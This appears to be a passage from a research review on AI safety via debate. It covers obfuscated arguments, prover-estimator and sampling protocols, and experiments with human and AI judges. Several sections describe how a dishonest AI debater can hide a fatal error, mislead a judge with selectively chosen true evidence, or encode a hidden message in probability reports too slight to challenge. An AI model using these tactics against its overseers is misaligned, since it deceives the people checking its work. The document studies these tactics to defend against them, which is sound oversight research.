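If Alice shows aspect 1 and Bob answers with aspect 3, Bob loses, even though aspect 3 matters just as much as aspect 2. Although this rule looks unfair, it lets the judge conclude that aspect 2 also favours Alice if Bob does not show it. If the judge allowed any reply, Bob's failure to show aspect 2 would be weak evidence, because he might have preferred to show another aspect.

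The rule still makes mistakes. When aspects 1 and 2 favour Alice and the other three favour Bob, Alice shows aspect 1, Bob has no permitted reply, and Alice wins when Bob should. No rule can make fewer than three errors with so little evidence. For AI debate, the practical suggestion is to ask the opponent about particular claims ("do you dispute that the tests cover empty input?") and infer nothing from the opponent's choice of topic.

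### Flaws that the opponent cannot point to

An opponent may see a flaw in an argument but be unable to explain it to the judge. In a study by Barnes and colleagues, debaters argued about physics puzzles in messages of at most 250 characters. One puzzle involved a floating iceberg with a large air bubble inside. A debater defending the wrong answer wrote that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the total displacement does not, and only an increase in the total would make the water spill. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could switch to the meaning of "displacement" that made that step true.

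Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know which step is now under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. With human debaters they had to approximate this, for instance by having a teammate wait outside the room. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but it addresses only flaws that the opponent can see.

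Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports a worse problem from further tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show how a false claim can survive when neither debater can locate the error. Let x be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. In a slightly simplified version of the example, she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one range must contain a factor, but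 neither knows which. If Bob, her opponent, picks a range at random, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then splits that range into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that he has picked the right range every time is one in a million.

The objection that would defeat Alice, that a particular range contains a factor, is in the full argument set, but neither debater can find it. Bob can truthfully say that there must be an error somewhere. In this example he could support this with the fast test, but most complicated arguments have no such test. If the judge accepted Bob's assertion without support, a dishonest debater could use the same assertion against any long, correct argument. If the judge rejects it, Alice's false claim stands because Bob cannot challenge it as the rules require.

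*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why Alice often can't write out her whole argument in steps that a human can check. That version may be too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning was short. Debate therefore has to break such arguments into pieces and examine only a few, which lets a debater hide an error among the pieces.

### Prover-estimator debate

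Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by asking the opponent, Bob, to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of requiring him to find the error. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither debater can locate a flaw, Bob can win, whereas Alice would win under the unchallenged-claim rule.

The debate begins with Alice answering a yes-or-no question and Bob stating the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probability Bob gave to her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

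1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a fixed number of subclaims. An agreed rule says how the answer to the claim depends on the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of answers to the subclaims is.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the agreed rule turns it into an answer to the claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
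5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the random one. The rewards also grow each round, so a debater who is finally caught in an error loses more than they gained from it earlier.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and Alice says this is too high. She splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true for it to hold. Bob gives each a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.64. On average, Alice earns the difference between his two estimates, 0.26, multiplied by the scale for that round. Bob can avoid this loss by keeping his estimates consistent, but then any error in his original estimate carries over to the subclaims, where Alice can keep challenging it until the judge decides.

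Bob can answer the false claim that x is prime by saying that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. This agrees with his view that x is not prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably choose a range without one. Bob gave that range a 90% chance of containing no factor, so he is off by only 0.1 and Alice earns very little.

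The guarantee for an honest Alice rests on two assumptions. She must know the correct answer to every subclaim she might use, and her way of splitting claims must be stable. Let z be the list of true answers to the subclaims, z′ a list with some random errors in it, and M the agreed rule. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε greater than 0:

if P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε.

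If each subclaim has a small chance of error, the claim's chance of error is at most ρ times as large. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps to be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the proof certain to fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first version of the condition contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem, and they published a corrected definition and proof in July 2026.

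If both assumptions hold and the debate has d levels, an honest Alice can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, which gives her an incentive to answer correctly. This upper limit does not require stability, so obfuscated arguments do not help her.

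The guarantee requires Bob to have more computing power than Alice, by an amount that includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that training finds Bob's best replies. Its main limitation is that a true claim fails if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

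### Testing a claim by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which shares four authors with the earlier work, removes some of these limits. Bob again chooses the subclaim, but he doesn't need to know which one is false. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If her argument is too sensitive to errors in single subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one.

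Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a bad one. If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 support it, a single bad paper among the 50 could reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so Alice loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

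The guarantee now holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But one debate is weak evidence, because with ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob is guaranteed only a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer. About 300 independent debates would raise that chance to 99%, which compares well with checking all 99³ statements at the bottom of the argument, nearly a million of them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better for such an argument. A claim that has survived 300 debates therefore deserves more trust than a claim that has survived one, even if nobody found a flaw in either.

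### True statements that nobody has reason to challenge

These guarantees cover only the answer to the question under debate. The judge also learns other things during the debate, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can steer what the judge learns and still get the right verdict. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice can prove in many ways that it is. If she also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, she can present evidence such as rusted bolts and missed inspections, and leave out equally good evidence about the bridge's design.

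Bob has no reason to object, because the evidence is true and disputing the cause of the damage would not help him show that the bridge is safe. In awareness logic, the judge is aware of an argument that poor maintenance caused the damage but not of any counter-argument, and so believes a claim that nobody tested. The unchallenged-claim rule should not cover beliefs like this one, because an opponent has a reason to challenge false claims only when they affect who wins.

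The paper analyzes a protocol in which Alice reports a probability at each of many steps and Bob can challenge any report that is clearly wrong. Alice shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message she wants to send. If the shifts are small enough, Bob has no grounds for a challenge and her chance of winning hardly changes. But the information the reports reveal about the message grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift.

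The proposed remedy is to let Bob also challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. Honest errors tend to cancel out over a run while a constant shift does not, so over 100 steps Bob can detect a shift about ten times smaller than he could in a single step. With this check, an honest debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and a debater whose shifts exceed the new limit wins at most once in 150 debates. The judge has more to verify, and Alice can still send a fainter message. The check also would not help with the bridge, where she misleads by choosing among accurate statements.

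### When silence is good evidence

An opponent's silence is good evidence for a claim if all of the following conditions hold. If any condition fails, the judge should treat the claim as untested rather than conceded.

- The opponent stood to gain by defeating this particular claim, and had no reason outside the debate to leave it alone.
- There was room for another objection. Either the opponent had turns left, or somebody asked directly whether they disputed the claim.
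- The opponent had access to the same files, data and background as the claimant.
- This opponent usually finds flaws of the relevant kind. One can measure this by planting known errors in similar claims and counting how many the opponent catches.
- The claimant had committed to one meaning of each important term before the opponent had to choose what to attack.
- The claim does not hang on a long series of steps any one of which could ruin it. If it does, a computer or a person has checked every step.
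- The judge would have understood a sound objection and given it proper weight. An opponent who expects the judge to dismiss a good objection has no reason to make it.

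## Checking the model against human judges

The model's predictions depend on the judge considering all the arguments in the debate and no others (the transcript assumption) and evaluating them by the rules of the logic (the weighing assumption). By the 1970s, psychologists were testing something very similar to the "no others" part of the transcript assumption, in experiments that gave people incomplete information and recorded the conclusions they drew. Research on people who judge AI debates is newer and bears on the model less directly, because it mostly tests whether they reach the right answer.

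### Finding out what a judge considered

The simplest method is free recall. After the verdict, the experimenter takes the transcript away and asks the judge to write down every argument that crossed their mind, including any that neither debater made. The judge may have skipped any argument in the transcript that is missing from the list, and probably supplied any listed argument that isn't in the transcript. But people can forget an argument that influenced them a few minutes earlier, and they can think of new ones while writing. A code reviewer may also remember that somebody mentioned empty input without ever having realised that this casts doubt on the tests.

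Asking judges for their reasons gives more direct evidence of how they decided. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people list reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one. They suspected that people look for support for the answer they prefer and disregard the evidence against it. If so, a simple request for reasons would mostly produce support for that answer. Asking for both sides avoids this, but it may prompt a judge to think of a counter-argument they would otherwise never have considered. If the experimenter asks after the verdict, the judge may invent a justification.

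People also have trouble saying how much each reason mattered to them. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports four experiments in which participants chose between schools and knew little about how much weight they had given each feature. A written reason is therefore better evidence that the judge was aware of an argument than that the argument affected the verdict.

The third method requires no self-report. The experimenter randomly divides judges into two groups and gives both the same debate, but adds an argument to one group's version. In the code review, one group would read only that the program passes its tests, and the other would also read that the tests omit empty input. If the groups reach different verdicts, the objection affected the result. If they don't, the explanation is unclear, because the first group may have thought of the objection unaided, or the second may have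 skipped or rejected it. The comparison also gives only an average, so it cannot show what any particular judge had in mind. The extra argument also makes one side's case longer, so the other version needs an irrelevant passage of equal length.

### Do people allow for arguments they have not heard?

Someone who hears only one side of a dispute might reason as if there were no other side, which is what Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic predicts if no reply comes to mind. They might think of the other side's arguments themselves. Or they might hold their belief less firmly because they expect a reply, without knowing what it would be. The logic cannot represent this last response, because its awareness set contains only particular arguments.

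In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short summaries of legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager had the police arrest a union representative who insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest. Some students read only the plaintiff's arguments, some only the defendant's, and some both. Each student then estimated how many of 20 other students, who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff.

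The experiment suits awareness logic because the arguments contained no new facts. Everyone had read, for example, that the union contract allowed the store to restrict such conversations, so students who saw only the plaintiff's case had the facts they needed to construct the store's defence. Brenner and colleagues also told these students repeatedly that the jurors had read more than they had.

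The students still leaned towards the side they had read. Averaged over six cases, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer versions of two of the cases on video, the one-sided averages were further apart, at 12.6 and 7.7. Students who had heard one side were also slightly more confident than those who had heard both. They gave narrower ranges for the number of votes, although their predictions were no more accurate.

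These numbers don't show that the students ignored the missing side completely, because no group predicted the votes of jurors who had also heard only one side. The students were also predicting other people's votes, which may differ from what they believed about the case themselves.

In the last experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half the students, before they made a prediction, whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The question only reminded students that other arguments existed, without supplying any, but it reduced the average gap between the two one-sided predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so the original bias seems to have come from not thinking about the other side rather than from a low opinion of it.

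Lists can have a similar effect. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed students fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that would not start. One group saw six named branches, such as ignition problems, plus a branch for all other problems. Two other groups saw only three of these named branches plus "all other problems". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

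Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 failures out of 100 under "other" and 39 under the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. For the group whose tree lacked those branches, "other" should have risen to 46.8, but it only about doubled. Much of that increase could occur without any allowance for the missing causes. If the students had forgotten the missing branches entirely and shared the 39 failures among the remaining branches in proportion, "other" would still have risen to about 12.8.

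Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. They knew that ignitions fail, so knowing about a cause is evidently not enough to make someone consider it. This suggests that expertise alone may not lead a debate judge to consider counter-arguments missing from the transcript.

But unawareness may not be the only explanation. People might be unsure what "other" covers, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities from a failure to think of causes. Similarly, a debate judge might trust the debaters to have mentioned anything important, which is different from never wondering what they left out.

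In both experiments, people had some warning that the information was incomplete. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave no warning. They asked 1,261 adults to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and to recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read only the neutral point and the three arguments for one side.

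| Arguments in the article | Share who recommended merging |
|---|---|
| Both sides | 55% |
| Only for merging | About 88% |
| Only for staying separate | About 23% |

People who had read one side felt just as well informed and just as competent to decide as the control group did. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 65 for the control group. The logic matches the broad pattern. In the logic, an unopposed argument produces a belief, whereas equal arguments on opposite sides block each other, which fits the control group's nearly even split.

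Gehlbach and colleagues then gave half of the one-sided readers the arguments they had missed. The researchers expected first impressions to persist, and about two thirds of these readers kept their original recommendation. But enough switched that the group as a whole recommended merging at about the same rate as the control group. At least for groups, this supports the model's prediction that the final set of arguments matters, regardless of the order in which they arrive. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that people would be harder to sway on a subject they already had strong opinions about.

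One set of experiments suggests that people sometimes allow for arguments they have not heard. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) measured how people's confidence changed after hearing two sides of a dispute, and found that a weak case for one side often made them more confident in the other. Presumably the listeners had expected a better case and took the weak one as a sign that nothing better existed. If so, they were allowing for that side's case before they heard it. In the logic, by contrast, an argument that the judge finds unconvincing drops out of the calculation, so it cannot count against its own side.

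On balance, the evidence favours neglect over discounting, but reminding people that the other side exists can shift them towards discounting. A debate usually provides this reminder because the judge can see two debaters. The judge may still neglect an objection that neither debater raises.

### What judges bring to the debate

Judges also have opinions before a debate begins. Carro and colleagues divided 507 people among five conditions. In each condition, about half held a true general belief about a topic and about half held a false one, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants first chose between two more specific statements, for example about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate about those statements and chose again.

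In the debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may have come from unsure people guessing again and scoring closer to 50%. Its final accuracy is perhaps a better guide than the gain, and it is only modestly above chance.

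Another condition is an indirect check on "no others". Small groups of people read a debate, answered individually and then discussed it. If they had thought of different objections that neither debater had made, the discussion should have spread them. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, as one would expect if people had little to add to the transcript. However, changes for better and for worse could have cancelled out.

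In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had much stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge specific factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and then answered again.

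Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. The mainstream judges and the sceptics both gained about seven percentage points from debate. In consultancy, the mainstream judges became less accurate and the sceptics more accurate, so debate had a clear advantage over consultancy only for the mainstream judges.

Judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates when their confidence was low, 50.0% when it was moderate and 33.3% when it was high. In the model, no argument can remove a basic belief, so a modeller should not code these first answers as basic, even when the judge felt sure of them. The logic also cannot represent how firmly people hold their opinions.

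The consultancies also test "no others", because only one side spoke. The table shows how often judges abandoned their first answer.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same answer | 135 | 10.4% |
| Wrong | The same answer | 90 | 18.9% |
| Right | The opposite answer | 140 | 50.7% |
| Wrong | The opposite answer | 83 | 74.7% |

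Judges switched answers in 31 of the 225 sessions in which the consultant agreed with them, although nobody was arguing for the other answer. Some may have thought of a counter-argument, or got one from the consultant by asking a question. Others may have reacted to a weak case, like the listeners that McKenzie and colleagues studied, or may never have been sure of their answer. In the third row, about half the judges kept a right answer although the consultant, the only other participant, argued against it. They may have had their own arguments or found the consultant's unconvincing.

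Participants could also have remembered arguments from earlier sessions, since they completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one debate. Anyone testing the transcript assumption should do the same or include the earlier transcripts in the judge's awareness set.

### When finding no objection becomes a reason

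People may also treat the lack of a counter-argument as support for a claim. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to check the language model GPT-4's answers to difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer rather than a debate, and they knew that such answers were usually but not always right. They researched it online for about 20 minutes and then stated how likely they thought it was to be right.

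GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the questions. On those questions, the research made participants more confident in the wrong answer on average, though their confidence grew less than when GPT-4 was right. Explaining their reasoning, many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI system, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

In awareness logic, finding no counter-argument leaves the judge's belief unchanged, but these participants treated an unsuccessful search as evidence for the answer. That can be reasonable if the search would probably have exposed an error. But half the participants worked from research questions suggested by GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so most of the searches they prompted would probably have missed the error.

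A debate judge could make the same mistake by becoming more confident each time an opponent's attack fails, even if the attacks are poor. To represent this, a modeller would have to add an argument such as "the opponent looked for a flaw and found none, so there is presumably no flaw". The judge would then be relying on a belief about the opponent, which evidence of the opponent's incompetence could undercut.

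### Does the style of an argument change its weight?

A judge who follows the logic considers only the content of an argument and how it relates to others, so its style should make no difference. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested something close to this using four detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known bias:

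- anchoring, which takes advantage of the influence of whatever people hear first;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- jargon that adds authority but no substance;
- verbosity.

Each of 369 people read one debate, either an original or a rewritten version, and named the culprit. Across all four styles, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the biasing style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The results are good evidence that at least some of the styles had an effect, but they don't show which ones.

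The facts of the stories stayed the same, but the arguments sometimes changed. In the verbosity condition, the rewritten side gained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who followed the logic perfectly could have changed sides for that reason. The fallacies are not a clean test either, because a judge may accept a bad defeasible rule and then apply it exactly as the logic requires. The fault is then in the rule, not in the weighing. Jargon and anchoring are better tests, with estimated shifts of 7.2 and 9.2 points, but both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

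The overall figure is also weak evidence of how much ordinary wordiness or jargon would matter, because Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their power to influence a judge. They first tried the rewritten debates on six language models, and kept only those that moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. People named the right suspect 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. So they sided with the first speaker about six times in ten, whether or not that speaker was right. This appears to contradict the model's prediction that order has no effect, but the suspects accused first may simply have looked guiltier, since there were only four stories and the same suspect's accuser always went first in each. Checking this would require running the same debates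 with the order reversed.

The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used a biasing style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Perhaps they noticed the style and trusted the argument less. In the logic, this would be an undercut that neither debater had made, so "no others" would fail. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more inclined to call it biased.

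### How far to rely on the assumptions

The "no others" assumption is a reasonable approximation for people who know little about a subject and aren't prompted to look further. Most people's judgments followed the arguments they had read, even when the missing ones were easy to construct. The assumption is less safe for judges with their own opinions or experience, and it may fail if somebody asks the judge what the other side would say.

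Almost no studies have tested whether judges consider everything in the transcript. Liu and colleagues made people spend a minimum time on each speech and mark it as read. This ensured that the speech was on the screen, but not that the reader considered each argument in it.

The weighing assumption is only roughly true. Some mixture of styles changed people's verdicts, and people can treat a weak case or a fruitless search as evidence in a way the logic doesn't allow. The prediction that order makes no difference held up well in the school experiment but may have failed in the detective debates.

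None of these debate studies measured the judges' awareness sets directly. Carro and colleagues recorded choices and confidence. Rahman and colleagues also collected written justifications, and 242 of the people in the detective study explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, so the arguments a judge has in mind may matter a good deal. But people gave these explanations after or along with their final answers, and may not have mentioned everything they considered.

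A more direct test could use the code review. Every judge would read the argument that the program passes its tests, and a random half would also read the objection that the tests omit empty input. The experimenter would ask all the judges which arguments they had in mind, and whether they accepted each premise and step. "No others" fails if a judge lists the objection without having read it. The weighing assumption fails if a judge who has read the objection lists it, accepts all of it and can think of no answer to it, but still believes the program is correct because of the tests. Since the questions could change the verdict, the experimenter should ask some judges before the verdict and others afterwards, and compare the two groups.

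## Checking the model against AI judges

The transcript assumption, that the judge considers all the arguments in the debate and no others, can fail for AI judges as well as for people. Unlike a person, who can skip a speech, an AI judge processes every word of the transcript it receives, but it can process an objection without using it. A model that reasons before answering can also come up with objections that neither debater made.

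### Text in the context is not yet an argument considered

A language model's context is all the text it can draw on when it writes: its instructions, the transcript and whatever it has written so far. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each new token a mechanism called attention assigns weights to the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, so one passage can gain weight only if others lose it. An objection can be in the context but get so little weight that it barely affects the verdict. A modeller who copies the whole context into the judge's awareness set may then predict the wrong verdict.

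Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured this effect in five small open models. Each context included a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence, one model gave the right number at least 96% of the time. When the surrounding text consisted of sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The less attention a model gave the original sentence, the worse it tended to do.

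Nothing in the text marked one of the river's codes as the right one, so a careful human reader couldn't have chosen between them either. In shorter contexts without a rival code, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher, even among many similar sentences about other things. The experiment therefore shows that contradictions hurt these models more than length does. This may be a problem for debate, where the two sides contradict each other by design, but it doesn't show that the models overlook objections a reader could have resolved.

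A judge may also find an objection and fail to apply it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse on longer inputs even when they can retrieve everything relevant and nothing distracts them. Some of that loss may come from hiding the extra text from the model's attention while leaving a gap where it stood. When Liu hid neutral text this way, retrieval accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, although the same text did no harm when visible. Length can still hurt reasoning. In the same study, visible blank space cut one model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 59% to 36%.

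Larger models have trouble with long inputs too. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four flagship models gave up on long searches, or gave hesitant wrong answers, well before they filled their context windows. Most experimental debates are far shorter than those searches; Carro and colleagues, for example, allowed each debater three turns of 100 words. Length is a bigger concern when the debate is about a long document, such as the record of an AI agent's work on a large program.

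### Objections that the judge brings or invents

AI judges have prior knowledge about the topic of a debate, and telling them to set it aside doesn't always work. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 AI judges mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The judges were supposed to mark against the new reference, and accuracy measured whether they did. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge believed, so the judges could evidently do the task. Common prompting remedies helped little.

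*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when marking, and warns that stronger models may be more prone to this. The warning is based on how GPT-5.2 behaved in other tests, but GPT-5 did well when Lee and colleagues tested it on marking. Modellers should test the judge they plan to use.

Some methods deliberately bring in the judge's own view. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge first answers the question, then uses its answer as the reference. Judges became better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but penalised correct answers when their own was wrong. In awareness logic, this method gives the judge an argument for its own answer before the debate starts, and that argument rebuts the arguments of any debater who disagrees.

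Judges can also think of objections during the debate. Many write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and that reasoning becomes part of the context the verdict depends on, so an objection that appears in the reasoning belongs in the awareness set.

Elasky and colleagues give a good and a bad example. In the good one, a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s, and the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge derived this limit for itself and then tried n = 3 and s = 3, a case that neither debater had run. The program would have accepted it, although the total cannot be less than 5. In the bad one, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it because of a bug it had made up. It claimed that the program overwrote the wrong list item when an index was −1, although the previous line ruled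 that case out.

The judge that invented a bug may have followed the logic perfectly. It had an objection in mind, believed the objection's premise and knew of no reply, so it gave up the claim. But the premise was false, and the objection wasn't in the transcript, so the "no others" part of the transcript assumption failed.

A judge's instructions affect its verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that a prompt encouraging scepticism made one judge reject many more correct answers without accepting many fewer wrong ones. But removing the sceptical instructions made the verdicts worse for a judge from another model family. A modeller therefore needs the judge's prompt as well as the transcript to predict which arguments the judge will consider.

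### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which one model, the proposer, answers a problem, and a copy of that model, the critic, can either agree with the answer or object to it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

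These judges could see the whole problem and answer, unlike the judges in the short-story experiment by Michael and colleagues. The critic could help only by pointing out something the judge had missed, not by revealing hidden evidence, so the experiment suits awareness logic well.

The measure of success was macro-F1. For each label, correct or incorrect, one computes

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

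and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and a lazy judge calls all of them correct. Its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, for the label "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.44. The measure penalises a judge that approves everything, which matters because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking: consultancy | The same: debate |
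|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy improved. Counting that result, the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. They came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. On the code tasks, adding a second consultant gave no reliable benefit, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gains.

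Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer. The judge must also check what the critic says instead of summarising it. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed together, we cannot tell from five pairings how much each condition matters.

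When the researchers gave the larger Qwen debates to a judge as strong as the debaters, debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Consultancy scores rose, while debate scores barely changed. A stronger judge probably finds more of the objections unaided, so a critic has less to add to the judge's awareness set.

The evidence on checking is rougher, since an AI model classified the judges' behaviour and no human verified a sample. But the problem is clear in one transcript, where a program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic identified zero as the failing case. The gpt-oss judge then made its own table, in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

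This judge did consider the input of zero, since its table had a row for it. But it held a false belief about the program, and the logic's premise filter removes the critic's objection because of that belief. Checking determines the judge's premises, and awareness logic describes what happens after that. A judge that traced the program correctly would have seen the failure for itself, without having to weigh one debater's testimony against the other's.

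### Why removing the rebuttals changed so little

Elasky and colleagues also showed judges only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, leaving out the later speeches made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

At first, this seems hard to reconcile with a logic in which a defence can restore a claim. If replies matter as much as the reply about the specification did in the code review, removing them should do some harm.

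However, defenders had little to do in these debates. A defence can rescue a true claim only if a critic has attacked it, and critics attacked correct answers in only 0.8% of the Gemini debates, 1.7% of the Opus debates and 3.5% of the larger Qwen debates. That is about 37 of more than 1,200 debates, and only three of the 37 were about logic puzzles. Even when critics did attack a correct answer, a judge that checks objections for itself could have found the reply without the defender.

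The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, did respond to the later speeches, which changed 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 from acceptance to rejection. Its error rate hardly changed, apparently because defences restored false claims as well as true ones for this judge.

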